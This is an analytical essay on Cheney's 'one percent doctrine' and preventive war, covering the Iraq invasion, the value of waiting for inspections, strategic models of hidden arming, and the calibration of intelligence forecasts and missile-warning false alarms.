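Kevin Drum's 2006 Washington Monthly review, *The One Percent Doctrine*, calls the doctrine a justification for ignoring unwanted analysis. Drum argues that nearly anything has a 1% chance of happening, so leaders who use that threshold can act whenever they like. He exaggerates, since most imaginable catastrophes are far less likely than that. But few people can tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance, so a leader who wants to act can usually claim that the threat meets the threshold.

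Sunstein (2003) makes a more basic objection in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. In its strong form, the principle requires action against a possible harm even without evidence that the harm is likely. Sunstein calls this "literally paralyzing" because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. Suppose there was a 1% chance that American raids in Pakistan would bring down its government and let extremists seize its warheads. Cheney's rule would require treating that as a certainty too, and would then forbid both raiding and holding back. To choose between them, policymakers would have to analyze and compare the two risks.

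In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein (2007) argues that governments need to know what they will lose from precautions as well as from inaction. He calls hazards that a precaution creates or makes worse "substitute risks". City Journal's review gives the example of closing America's borders because a cargo ship might be carrying a nuclear weapon. The doctrine seems to require this, yet the closure might kill thousands of people by increasing global poverty.

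In his review of the book, Waldron applies the point to Iraq. The invasion led to tens or hundreds of thousands of Iraqi deaths and a long, expensive occupation. It also left the United States unable to use force under the doctrine anywhere else. This last consequence is serious if 1% threats are common, because a government that commits its army to the first has no forces left for the others. Waldron thinks Sunstein pays too little attention to who suffers the harm, in this case mostly Iraqis, who had no say in the decision.

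Few people apply the precautionary principle consistently. According to Cayman Compass' *Going Cheney on climate* (2009), Sunstein pointed out on his blog that Cheney seemed to be endorsing the principle that environmentalists apply to climate change. Stern and Wiener note that the Bush administration rejected the Kyoto Protocol partly because the science was incomplete, while many of the administration's opponents favored precaution on climate change but wanted proof that Iraq was a threat.

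Fear may explain some of this. Sunstein (2003), in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect*, argues that when people feel strong emotions, they focus on how bad an outcome would be and neglect how likely it is. Cheney spoke two months after the September 11 attacks, when officials were expecting another. The blogger tristero, in *The One Percent Doctrine*, accuses the administration of making the opposite error before the attacks, by treating a highly probable al-Qaeda attack as if it had a 1% chance and doing nothing.

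### What a 1% threat deserves

Cheney had good reason to distrust reassuring estimates in November 2001. The WMD Commission found that analysts had no hard data when they judged that bin Laden didn't have a nuclear device. They had also missed much of al-Qaeda's biological weapons programme, which was more advanced than they thought. But doubting an estimate doesn't justify replacing it with 100%. If Cheney suspected that a 1% chance was really 10%, he should have acted on a figure between the two.

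"Response" can also include measures short of a strike. An expected loss of 5,000 lives a year justifies a great deal of inquiry, protection and diplomacy, and the United States mostly used such measures in dealing with the Pakistani scientists. It pressed Pakistan to question them, and in December 2001 it froze their assets and those of their charity. Bergen reports that the United States also gave Pakistan about $100 million after the attacks to help secure its nuclear weapons.

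Security of this kind works against many threats at once. According to Bergen, the simplest nuclear bomb needs 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, while all the known thefts between 1993 and 2006 came to less than eight kilograms. Without the uranium, a terrorist group cannot make such a bomb, even with scientists' help. A government facing a hundred threats, each with a 1% chance of being real, could guard the uranium without knowing which threat was real and without launching 99 mistaken strikes.

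Modest measures are also easier to change as evidence comes in. A policy that ignores probability gives leaders no reason to adjust when the probability changes. Drum thought Bush and Cheney's reaction was understandable in the first months, but that a year later they had not adjusted their approach despite knowing much more about the real threat.

### Did the doctrine lead to the Iraq war?

The doctrine cannot have led to the invasion of Afghanistan, which began on 7 October 2001, before the briefing. Suskind's publicity for the book nevertheless claims that the doctrine drove "everything", from the war in Afghanistan to the war in Iraq.

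The case for its influence on Iraq is stronger. Stern and Wiener quote the National Security Strategy of September 2002, in which the administration promised to act "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". Bush argued that the country could not wait for final proof. Officials said that Saddam Hussein had to prove he had no banned weapons. Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, complained that the administration treated "unaccounted for" weapons as if they existed.

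But none of these statements justifies acting on a 1% chance. The uncertainty in the strategy was about when and where an attack would come, and Bush claimed to have "clear evidence of peril". Waldron writes that few of the officials who sincerely thought Iraq might have such weapons would have put the chance as low as 1%, and he suggests one in five or one in three as more typical. The WMD Commission wrote, in a letter quoted by the Arms Control Association, that the intelligence was "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments". Leaders who trusted this intelligence did not need a special rule for unlikely threats.

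The doctrine also cannot explain why the United States invaded Iraq rather than another country. Iran, North Korea and Pakistan all posed risks that someone could have put above 1%, and Pakistan had nuclear scientists and nuclear weapons. Other motives probably mattered more. Waldron thinks the real purpose was to show what happens to a regime that defies the United States, while Stern and Wiener mention spreading democracy, deterring other states and controlling oil as possible motives.

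More plausibly, the attitude behind Cheney's remark made officials less careful. Stern and Wiener accept that even a low probability of Iraqi weapons could have justified a war that leaders expected to be cheap and safe. But they doubt that anyone had properly examined those expectations, and suggest that doing so could well have changed the decision.

The fear was that Saddam Hussein would give such weapons to terrorists, but Bergen argues that governments are unwilling to hand them to groups they do not control. Suppose there was a one in five chance that Iraq had the weapons, and a one in twenty chance that having them would lead to a catastrophic attack. The chance of an attack was then 1%. Even if a war was certain to prevent the attack, a war that killed 50,000 people would have been worthwhile only if the attack would have killed more than five million.

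## When is it better to wait for more evidence?

The threshold formula compares striking now with never striking, but a minister can usually also wait a few months, learn more and then decide. A government that waits can still choose to strike until it loses the chance, whereas it cannot undo a strike. The value of waiting is the loss a government can expect to avoid by learning more before it takes a damaging and irreversible step.

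A commenter on Healy's post complained that Posner's calculation left out the loss of the chance to start the same war later, perhaps on better terms. Finance textbooks had told firms since about 1994 to count the loss of such an option as a cost. Under Quiggin's post, another reader asked whether the United States could undo the Iraq war by putting Saddam Hussein back in power. That might have restored the government, but it would not have brought back the people who had died.

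### What a test is worth

In the simplest case, an attack would cost 100, and a strike that always works and provokes nobody costs 10, so the threshold is 10%. If the threat has a 20% chance of being real, striking now costs 10 and doing nothing has an expected cost of 20, so striking is better under the formula.

Now suppose an inspection will report in six months. It detects 90% of real threats and wrongly flags 10% of unreal ones. If the threat is real, there is a 10% chance that the attack will come before the report. The table shows 1,000 such cases, 200 of them involving real threats, in which the minister waits and then strikes only if the inspection flags a threat.

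| What happens | Cases | Cost of each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack comes before the report | 20 | 100 | 2,000 |
| The inspection detects a real threat, and the minister strikes | 162 | 10 | 1,620 |
| The inspection misses a real threat, and the attack comes | 18 | 100 | 1,800 |
| The inspection flags an unreal threat, and the minister strikes by mistake | 80 | 10 | 800 |
| The inspection clears an unreal threat | 720 | 0 | 0 |

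With waiting, the total is 6,220, or about 6.2 per case, which is about 3.8 less than with striking at once. Waiting also cuts the number of mistaken strikes from 800 to 80. But it lets through 38 attacks that an immediate strike would have prevented, and a minister who waits has to be ready to defend that.

The benefit of waiting depends on how likely the attack is to come before the new evidence. If there were no chance of that, the expected loss from waiting would be 4.6. Each percentage point of risk adds about 0.16, so at a risk of one third the expected loss reaches 10, the same as from striking now. Above that risk, the minister should strike.

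With the 10% risk of an early attack, waiting for the inspection is better unless the threat has more than about a 34% chance of being real. Without the prospect of a good test, the threshold for an immediate strike would be 10%. A poor test may not be worth waiting for. If the inspection detected only 70% of real threats and wrongly flagged 30% of unreal ones, the expected loss from waiting would be about 11.

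Waiting is also pointless if no possible result would change the decision. Barnes and Stoll (2007), in *Preemptive and Preventive War*, give the example of a state with a 60% chance of developing banned weapons and a 30% chance of using them if it does, so the chance of an attack is 18%. Inspectors might establish whether the weapons programme exists, but not whether the state would use the weapons. If they found a programme, the chance of an attack would rise only to 30%. Their report could change the decision if the minister would strike at a 10% or 20% chance of an attack, but if the threshold were 40%, nothing they found would justify a strike.

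### The closing window

The main argument against waiting is that the chance to strike may disappear. Condoleezza Rice, President Bush's national security adviser, made this argument on CNN's *Late Edition* (2002), six months before the invasion of Iraq. She said there would always be some uncertainty about how quickly Saddam Hussein could acquire nuclear weapons, "but we don't want the smoking gun to be a mushroom cloud". She opposed waiting for "100 percent surety" because it might come only when something landed on American territory.

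Rice was right that a government should not wait for certainty. The minister in the example strikes after a positive inspection, when the chance that the threat is real is about 67%, which is more than enough to strike. But this is no reason to strike without waiting for a test that will be ready in a few months. To justify not waiting for the test, Rice needed evidence that the threat might materialise before it was complete.

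She did point out that the United States had expected the first Soviet atomic bomb in 1955, and it came in 1949. She also noted that in 1991 inspectors found Iraq had been perhaps six months from a crude nuclear device, much closer than anyone had thought. Such mistakes are a good reason to raise the estimated chance that a weapon will arrive early, but they do not show that the chance was anywhere near a third in 2002.

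In her testimony to the 9/11 Commission, Rice argued that democracies tend to wait until a threat is too dangerous to ignore or until it is too late. Her examples included German attacks on American shipping before 1917 and Hitler's treaty violations in the 1930s. But Germany acted openly in both cases. Governments hesitated over how to respond, and more intelligence would not have helped them much.

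The closing-window argument is strongest when waiting would do serious harm and produce little new evidence. In *A History of Thankfully Lost Opportunities*, Richard Betts (2003) considers Israel's attack on Egypt and Syria in June 1967 the one pre-emptive war that was clearly right. The evidence that the Arab states were preparing to attack was as good as such evidence gets. Israel had also called up its reserves to match their armies, and it could not keep so many workers in uniform for long without risking economic collapse.

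Sometimes a government knows the date by which it would have to strike. Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that the Syrian reactor at al-Kibar had not started operating when Israel bombed it. Barnes and Stoll point out that attackers have a reason to strike before weapons or their components could contaminate the surrounding area. The risk of contamination is a good argument against waiting past that date, but the government can keep collecting evidence until shortly before it.

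A government can sometimes pay to keep a later strike possible. Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) recommends that when regulators face an irreversible harm and know little about its size or likelihood, they buy an "option" to prevent it later. For a defence minister, this could mean keeping aircraft within range or developing a bomb that can reach a deeper bunker. In the example, it would be worth spending up to 3.8 on such measures if waiting were impossible without them.

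Other windows exist mainly because each side fears the other. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022) models two players who can gather information before choosing between a risky action and a safe one. When information is easy to get and each player has a reason to move first, they learn less and act on weaker evidence than a lone player would. Betts gives the example of the First World War, when the great powers' plans relied on rapid mobilisation, so once one began mobilising, the others felt they had to follow or be caught unprepared.

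### The inspections in Iraq

When the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, a test like the one in the example was already under way. UN inspectors had returned on 27 November 2002. Blix (2003), in *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*, told the Security Council on 7 March that his teams could inspect sites all over the country without notice. He reported that they had found no underground facilities for chemical or biological weapons, and no evidence of the mobile laboratories that intelligence agencies had described. He expected that resolving the main remaining questions would take months, not weeks or years.

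The nuclear inspectors seemed closer to an answer, so evidence about the nuclear threat was likely to arrive first. Rice had told CNN that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes suited only to a nuclear weapons programme. According to PBS (2003), Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the same Council meeting that the tubes appeared to be for rockets and that he expected to deliver a thorough assessment of Iraq's nuclear capabilities "in the near future".

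The UN withdrew its inspectors less than two weeks later, after Britain and the United States warned about their safety. UN News' *Outlining disarmament tasks for Iraq, Blix laments lack of time for inspections* reports that Blix regretted having no more time.

Quiggin recalls that supporters of the war had two main reasons for not waiting: troops could not fight in the Iraqi summer, and they could not stay on standby in Kuwait until the summer ended. These were real drawbacks, but small compared with the cost of the war. The more a strike costs, the more a government stands to gain by checking first. If the strike in the example cost 15 instead of 10, the chance of an early attack would have to be almost 60% to justify striking without waiting.

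Blix's report does contain a better argument for urgency. He thought Iraq was cooperating because of strong outside pressure, much of it from the army on its border. If the troops had gone home, the inspections might have become less informative. Waiting therefore carried the added burden of keeping the troops there. Still, Blix was asking only for months more, and he also described a permanent monitoring system that would raise the alarm if Iraq revived a banned programme.

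### An opponent who can hide

The opponent chooses whether to arm, and its choice depends on what it expects the minister to find out and do. The discussion so far has left out this choice and treated the threat as a fixed fact that the minister tries to discover.

In *Known Unknowns*, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro (2014) model a weak state that can invest in a weapon that would shift the balance of power, and a strong state that can go to war to stop it. The strong state would rather fight than let the weak one arm, but it doesn't want to fight a state that isn't arming. If the strong state can see every investment, there is peace, because the weak state knows that arming would provoke a war that leaves it worse off.

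If the weak state has a chance of arming undetected, it may try to finish a weapon before the strong state finds out. It cannot prove that it won't, so the strong state cannot assume it is safe just because its spies have found nothing. If the strong state never struck without proof, the weak state would take the chance and arm. But if the strong state always struck, the weak state would gain nothing by arming, and there would be no reason to strike. The stable outcome is that the weak state sometimes arms and the strong state sometimes strikes without conclusive evidence, which means that some strikes hit states that are not arming.

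Debs and Monteiro also find that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to hit states that are not arming. The threshold formula helps explain why. A strong state will strike in some uncertain cases and not in others only if it expects to be equally well off either way, so the chance that the other side is arming must be exactly at the strike threshold. Suppose a strike would do the strong state 10 units of harm and letting the other state arm would do it 100. If strikes work half the time, the threshold is 20%, so 80% of the strikes made on inconclusive evidence are mistaken. If strikes always work, the threshold is 10%, and 90% of them are mistaken. Effective strikes deter states from arming, so fewer of the states still under suspicion are actually doing so.

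On this account, the United States invaded because Iraq could not commit to staying unarmed and the Americans could not be sure it was unarmed. Better detection is then more valuable than in the example, because inspectors who stay in a country inform the strong state and also discourage the weak one from arming.

### Why an unarmed state might refuse inspection

Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder*, argue that opening up to inspection can harm even a state with nothing to hide. Before 2003, even many members of Iraq's ruling circle believed that Saddam Hussein possessed banned weapons. Admitting that he had none would have weakened him at home and, he thought, might have encouraged Iran or Israel to attack.

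In their model, a state secretly decides whether to build a bomb. If it doesn't, it can prove this by opening its facilities. Some states would lose little by doing so, while others would rather be attacked, and the potential attacker cannot tell which kind of state it faces. If the facilities stay closed, the attacker receives an intelligence report of "bomb" or "no bomb", and both sides know how often such reports are right. The attacker then decides whether to attack the facilities, which would always destroy any bomb there. It would rather attack by mistake than leave a bomb in place.

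In the paper's example, the state wants a bomb much more than it wants to be left alone. The reports are right 80% of the time, and 90% of states never accept inspection. The other 10% accept it and are safe. The states that refuse build a bomb 82% of the time, because there is a fair chance the attacker's spies will miss it.

The attacker always strikes after a "bomb" report. So many of the states that refuse inspection are building bombs that, even after a "no bomb" report, there is a 53% chance that the state is building one. At that probability, attacking and holding back are equally good for the attacker, and it attacks after 37.5% of "no bomb" reports. An unarmed state that refuses inspection therefore has a 50% chance of being attacked, which combines a 20% chance of an attack after a false "bomb" report with a 30% chance of an attack after a correct "no bomb" report.

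Better intelligence changes both sides' behaviour. The model's formulas imply that if reports were right 95% of the time, states would build a bomb only about 6% of the time, and an unarmed state would face less than a 5% chance of attack. The overall chance of an attack would fall from 73% to about 9%. Less accurate intelligence makes the attacker more aggressive because the other side is more tempted to build. An unarmed state could gain by leaking accurate information to its enemy's spies.

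This result holds only for states willing to risk a great deal for a bomb. If a state values being left alone highly enough, the attacker is cautious no matter how accurate its intelligence is.

The model also shows that refusing inspection may be only weak evidence of weapons. Every state that builds a bomb refuses, but in the worked case so do about 62% of those that don't. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.6, so a minister who began with a 50% estimate that a state was building a bomb should raise it to about 62% after a refusal. Rice told CNN that the burden of proof was on Saddam Hussein to show that he had disarmed. That may have been a fair reading of his obligations under UN resolutions, but his failure to prove disarmament was weaker evidence of weapons than it seemed.

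The model's least realistic assumption is that both sides know exactly how accurate the intelligence is, so the attacker makes full allowance for its spies' mistakes. An overconfident government would trust its spies too much and might strike on an unreliable report. Jelnov and colleagues also have in mind pinpoint attacks with few deaths, whereas Iraq, their main example, was an invasion.

### Preventive attacks that nobody made

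Opponents can also change for reasons that have nothing to do with intelligence or deterrence. Betts describes two cases in which Americans seriously considered a preventive attack. In the early 1950s, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews and General Orvil Anderson were among those who favoured attacking the Soviet Union, and the idea was studied early in the Eisenhower administration. In the 1960s, officials considered destroying China's nuclear facilities. Many people at the time saw Stalin and Mao as fanatics who could not be deterred, much as many later saw Saddam Hussein.

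Betts concludes that it was wise to contain the Soviet Union and China and wait. Stalin died in 1953, and in the early 1970s President Nixon's secret diplomacy turned Mao from a dire threat into a tacit ally against the Soviet Union. Betts finds no past preventive war that was clearly right. Even Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor, which many people admire, may have spurred the Iraqi weapons programme as much as it delayed it. The political scientist Dan Reiter likewise found preventive war an unattractive way to deal with nuclear, biological and chemical threats.

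Betts accepts that Posner's example, the Rhineland in 1936, is the best case for acting early. But he notes that nobody at the time thought another war was inevitable, and that removing the Nazis would not have settled Germany's grievances. In 1950, by contrast, many people in the West thought a third world war was a serious possibility, but it didn't happen.

The peaceful end of the Cold War is weak evidence that the risk of leaving the Soviet Union alone was small. If doing so had carried a 1% chance of nuclear war each year, the chance of getting through forty years without one would have been about 67%. If the yearly risk had been only 0.1%, the chance would have been 96%. The peaceful outcome is therefore only about 1.4 times as likely at the lower risk. It is somewhat better evidence against the view that war was inevitable.

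A fairer way to judge the decision is by what American leaders knew when they made it. Barnes and Stoll list reasons why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union. Presidents disliked the idea and worried about how the world would react. The country had too few atomic weapons for a complete air campaign, the Soviet army could have retaliated in Europe, and there were other ways to contain the threat. These were good reasons to hold back even for someone who thought Stalin probably meant to attack.

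## How accurate are intelligence estimates of distant threats?

A minister can apply a strike threshold only if the intelligence service's probabilities are reliable, and few services know how reliable theirs are. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence organisations do not track whether their forecasts come true. Canada is the best-documented exception.

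### The Canadian record

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined forecasts in reports written between March 2005 and December 2011 by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government. In internal versions of the reports, the analysts gave each forecast a probability on a scale from 0 to 10. One forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Experts from outside the team later checked what had happened.

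Of the 1,514 forecasts, 94% were on the right side of 50%. Discrimination and calibration were both very good. The main flaw was underconfidence, as events the analysts called likely happened more often than they predicted, and events they called unlikely happened less often.

Mandel and Barnes left out the roughly one-fifth of numerical forecasts whose outcomes were unclear, as well as forecasts that used words such as "could" or "might" without a number. To check whether this made the analysts look more accurate than they were, they used the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The analysts averaged 0.074, and adding back either group of forecasts raised this only to between 0.09 and 0.10. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill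 in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), Mandel and Barnes converted the verbal probabilities in 2,013 forecasts into numbers and again found very good calibration with some underconfidence.

By contrast, the NATO officials in Friedman's survey were overconfident. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time, and their average score of 0.28 was worse than if they had answered 50% to every question. Unlike the officials, the Canadians were writing about their own regions and had to defend their forecasts to managers and colleagues.

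The two groups' figures therefore need opposite corrections. Mandel and Barnes calculated that the Canadian forecasts would have been better calibrated if every 75% had been raised to 90%. Friedman advises officials who think something is likely to treat the chance as closer to 60% than 90%. A minister who hears "75%" needs the track record of the people who produced it to know whether to raise or lower it.

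There is less evidence about American intelligence analysts. Friedman cites a study in which Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner examined 99 of their forecasts and found them overconfident on some subjects, underconfident on others and poorly calibrated overall.

### How hard were the questions?

Replying to the Canadian study in *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) pointed out that 59% of the forecasts looked less than six months ahead and 96% less than a year. More than half had almost perfect scores, which suggests that many of the questions were easy. But it is hard to tell how easy a question was, even afterwards. If an analyst says that Chinese and Japanese forces will probably not clash by a certain date, and they don't, the question looks easy, but one nervous junior officer might have started a clash.

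Tetlock and Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, the winning team in forecasting tournaments that the American intelligence community funded between 2011 and 2015. Five university groups competed to predict events such as naval clashes in the South China Sea. The Good Judgment Project recruited volunteers, trained some of them in probability, put some into teams and combined their forecasts. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (Martin, 2026) analysed 694,442 of these forecasts, made by 9,480 people on 303 yes-or-no questions.

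The volunteers as a whole were moderately overconfident. According to Friedman, events they rated 95% likely happened about 85% of the time. But the best teams scored about as well as the Canadian analysts, and Martin writes that the project beat professional analysts who had access to classified information. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* followed 743 participants over two years and found that the same people tended to do well throughout, so their success was not just luck.

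Secret information may matter more for assessing a hidden weapons programme than for answering the tournament questions, many of which an attentive newspaper reader could follow. The longest forecasts in Martin's data looked 549 days ahead, so the tournaments also provide little evidence about forecasting a threat that might take ten years to develop.

### Nuclear forecasts over 25 years

A small study examined a problem closer to the minister's. In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock asked a total of 47 forecasters how likely each of about twenty countries was to test and declare a nuclear weapon within 5, 10 and 25 years. The last forecasts could not be scored until 2022. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues report that nuclear weapons specialists did better than other well-educated forecasters.

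| | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Average 25-year probability for countries that did declare a weapon | 72% | 52% |
| Average 25-year probability for countries that did not | 9% | 13% |
| Share of forecasts above 50% that proved wrong, over all periods | 23% | 45% |

These results show that forecasters can distinguish more likely outcomes from less likely ones far in advance, at least on the spread of nuclear weapons. Experts on border disputes and secession did no better than other people at predicting changes to borders. The nuclear result is also weaker than the number of forecasts suggests, because only India, Pakistan and North Korea declared weapons. If North Korea's government had collapsed in the 1990s, many of the correct forecasts would have been wrong.

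Some of the wrong forecasts may also have been reasonable. Anyone who expected Iran to have a bomb by 2022 was wrong, but sanctions, sabotage and diplomacy may have helped to stop it. Intelligence analysts quoted by MITRE, an American research organisation, similarly complain that a forecast may have been accurate even if the predicted event doesn't happen. The problem is greatest for warnings that lead to a strike, since the strike may change the outcome. Forecasts that nobody acted on are less affected, so they are a better test of an agency's calibration.

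### Why a 1% estimate can hardly be checked

Acquiring a weapon is also much more common than using one. In 1997 Tetlock asked the same forecasters how likely it was that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years. The specialists' average estimate was 5% and the others' was 13%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better, but if somebody had, the others would have scored better. Tetlock and colleagues note that nobody will ever know whether the true risk between 1997 and 2022 was 5% a year or a billion times smaller.

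An intelligence service needs about 300 comparable, independent cases without an attack before it can say with 95% confidence that threats of a certain kind have less than a 1% chance of leading to one. If the true chance were exactly 1%, the chance of seeing no attack in *n* cases would be 0.99ⁿ. This is still 37% for 100 cases, so seeing no attack in that many would not be surprising. It falls below 5% only when *n* reaches 299.

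| Rate to be ruled out | Cases needed with no attack |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A service that faced ten such threats a year would need thirty years to reach 299 cases, and by then the first cases might no longer resemble the latest ones. If one attack came, the service would need about 470 cases. Any threat the government struck would be excluded from the count.

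Reassuring evidence builds up slowly, but a single attack can change the estimate greatly. Suppose the minister is unsure whether the rate of attack is 1% or 10%. Each case without an attack lowers the odds of the higher rate by only about 9%, whereas one attack multiplies them by ten.

The existing studies cannot fill the gap, partly because their scales were too coarse. Neither the Canadian analysts nor Tetlock's forecasters could choose a probability between 0 and 10%, and Tetlock's forecasters answered zero 65% of the time. The correction that improved the Canadian forecasts would also have changed every 10% forecast to zero. That is harmless for most political questions, but a minister with a strike threshold of 5% would lose the 10% warnings that exceeded it.

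In Friedman's survey, officials' low estimates tended to be too low. Statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time, and those they called "remote", which now means 1% to 5% on the official American scale, were true 12% of the time. These results don't justify tripling every small estimate of an attack. Many of the survey's statements were true, so an official who dismissed one for poor reasons was quite likely to be wrong. If only one in a thousand feared attacks happens, most people who dismiss one will be right, even if their reasons are poor.

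Breaking an estimate of nuclear terrorism into steps, such as getting the uranium, building a bomb and delivering it, can help because each step is easier to compare with past cases than the whole attack. But the result is only as reliable as the estimate for the weakest step, and there may be no past cases of a group getting the uranium.

### Do probabilities for unique events mean anything?

Some people go further and say that probabilities make no sense for events that happen only once. They argue that nobody can count how often Saddam Hussein would have attacked, because there was only one of him. James Mattis, later the American defence secretary, wrote in 2008 that it is not scientifically possible to predict the outcome of a military action accurately.

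In *War and Chance*, Friedman calls people who hold this view agnostics. He replies that anyone who supports a policy must believe it has a good enough chance of success. A minister who refuses to estimate that chance still relies on a belief about it, but nobody else can examine that belief. If such beliefs were worthless, we would have no reason to think one policy more likely to succeed than another, and arguing about policy would be pointless.

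In standard decision theory, a probability for a unique event describes how strongly someone believes it will happen. A minister who gives a threat a 30% chance should be as willing to bet on it as on drawing a red ball from a bag in which 30 of the 100 balls are red. Researchers can still check the minister's calibration by taking all the events he rates at 30% and counting how many happen, even if the events have nothing else in common. The forecasting tournaments tested predictions about unique events as different as Serbia's application to join the European Union and a naval clash in the South China Sea.

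A more moderate agnostic might accept rough estimates but object to precise numbers. Friedman concludes from nearly a million forecasts that analysts can reliably give numerical probabilities, and that keeping them vague wastes some of what the analysts know. His evidence is persuasive for the kind of question used in forecasting tournaments, but it doesn't show that anyone can tell a 1% threat from a 2% threat, because no comparable set of forecasts exists for rare catastrophes. An analyst can still sincerely and consistently believe that a threat has a 1% probability, but a minister should not order a strike on that estimate if the strike would be wrong at 0.5%.

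Another worry is that numbers make guesses look rigorous. Friedman tested this in experiments with more than 600 national security professionals and found that explicit probabilities made them more cautious about risking lives. Small differences in probability also affected their choices, although many had insisted that such differences wouldn't. This sensitivity is good when the differences reflect real knowledge, but at very low probabilities it could lead officials to act on meaningless differences.

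### The missile gap and Iraq before 1991

Intelligence services have made serious errors, both overestimating and underestimating threats. In August 1958 the American agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy and others warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour during the 1960 election campaign. By September 1961, after satellites had begun photographing Soviet territory, the agencies put the number of launchers at 10 to 25. The Soviet Union probably had only about four ready for use, and the United States was ahead. The analysts had estimated what Soviet factories could build, but Soviet leaders had decided not to build many of their first missile, which was huge and slow to prepare for launch.

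Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, was convinced that analysts would soon forecast world events with scientific accuracy. *Beacon and Warning* (2018), a history of the office, calls its record "decidedly mixed".

Inspectors and analysts, by contrast, underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the Gulf War of 1991. International inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites and reported nothing seriously wrong, but after the war inspectors discovered a large secret programme. Iraq had been enriching uranium partly with calutrons, giant electromagnetic machines that the United States had used for its first bomb and then abandoned. Few analysts had thought to look for such an old method. Estimates of how far Iraq had been from a bomb run to a few years, and the six months that Rice cited is among the shortest.

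Both errors arose because analysts filled gaps in the evidence with assumptions about what a sensible opponent would do. They assumed that the Soviet Union would build missiles as fast as it could and that Iraq would not use an obsolete method.

### Why punishing one error encourages the other

After 1991 no analyst wanted to underestimate Iraq again, and in 2002 the American agencies overestimated it. Tetlock and Mellers think this kind of swing is predictable. When politicians attack an agency for a mistake, its easiest response is to avoid repeating that mistake. It can do this by changing how much evidence it requires before giving a warning, without getting any better at telling real threats from imaginary ones.

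Suppose an agency examines 100 suspected threats, 10 of which are real. It detects 7 of the real ones and wrongly flags 9 of the other 90. After a public outcry over the 3 it missed, it lowers its standard of evidence, and now detects 9 real threats but wrongly flags 27 others. The agency can truthfully say it cut missed attacks by two-thirds, but its false alarms have tripled.

Before the change, the government suffers 3 attacks and makes 16 strikes, and afterwards it suffers 1 attack and makes 36 strikes. The outcry has changed who gets hurt, but if an attack does 100 units of harm and a strike that always works does 10, the total harm is 460 units under either standard.

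It also makes the agency's probabilities harder to use. The strike threshold already takes into account that a missed attack is worse than a mistaken strike. If analysts raise a 10% estimate to 30% because they fear being blamed for a missed attack, the minister will count the greater harm of a missed attack twice. Analysts should report the probability they believe and leave the minister to decide how much risk to accept.

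Analysts may be tempted to protect themselves with vague language instead. Friedman's review of past intelligence failures suggests that this can backfire by letting critics make the estimate seem worse than it was. Critics can treat "a serious possibility" as a false alarm if nothing happens, or as a feeble warning if something does.

A published score would give analysts a better defence, but it has to penalise them enough for dismissing a rare disaster. Tetlock and Mellers note that an analyst who was wrong only once, but missed the Third World War, should not expect praise. Under the Brier score, an analyst who gave that war a 1% chance would get a penalty of 0.98, and one who gave it 10% would get 0.81, which is not much better. Tetlock and colleagues prefer a logarithmic score for such events, under which the penalties would be 4.6 and 2.3, so the first analyst's would be twice as large.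 Analysts would still get their best expected score by stating what they believe, so they would have no reason to exaggerate.

Agencies can also learn from their errors without making the opposite ones. Friedman cites Nicholas Miller's study of 199 American judgments about the spread of nuclear weapons, which were very overconfident at first. The judgments were highly inaccurate in the late 1950s, when the agencies were also overestimating Soviet missiles, but highly accurate in the 1960s. Miller attributes the improvement to analysts learning from their early failures. They could learn because countries they had expected to seek the bomb did not, and nobody had bombed those countries in the meantime.

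## How often do warning systems raise false alarms, and what has stopped a response?

Officers watching for nuclear missiles have only minutes to judge a warning, while an analyst who doubts a forecast about a weapons programme can ask for another month. Wright and Fetter (2026) set out the American timetable in *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems*. A long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. Satellites detect its hot exhaust within about a minute, and by the fourth minute officers must report no, medium or high confidence in the threat. The president then hears of it and has until roughly the 17th minute to choose a response.

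Equipment raises an alarm of this kind, and people then decide whether to believe it.

### How often alarms happen

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by the American senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), gives the best public count of false alarms, covering the eighteen months to June 1980. Duty officers who saw an odd reading held a missile display conference. If the reading might be a real threat, senior commanders joined a threat assessment conference. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president.

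| Type of conference | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 147 |
| Threat assessment | 4 |
| Missile attack | 0 |

The United States therefore had about a hundred alarms a year if every possible threat counts, or two to three if only serious ones do. Two of the four serious alarms began with real objects. A radar misidentified a falling rocket body as a missile, and a Soviet training exercise included a launch that seemed to be heading for the United States. The other two came from faults inside the warning system. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks, thought its computers and communications equipment sent false data two or three times a year, but it had kept no records.

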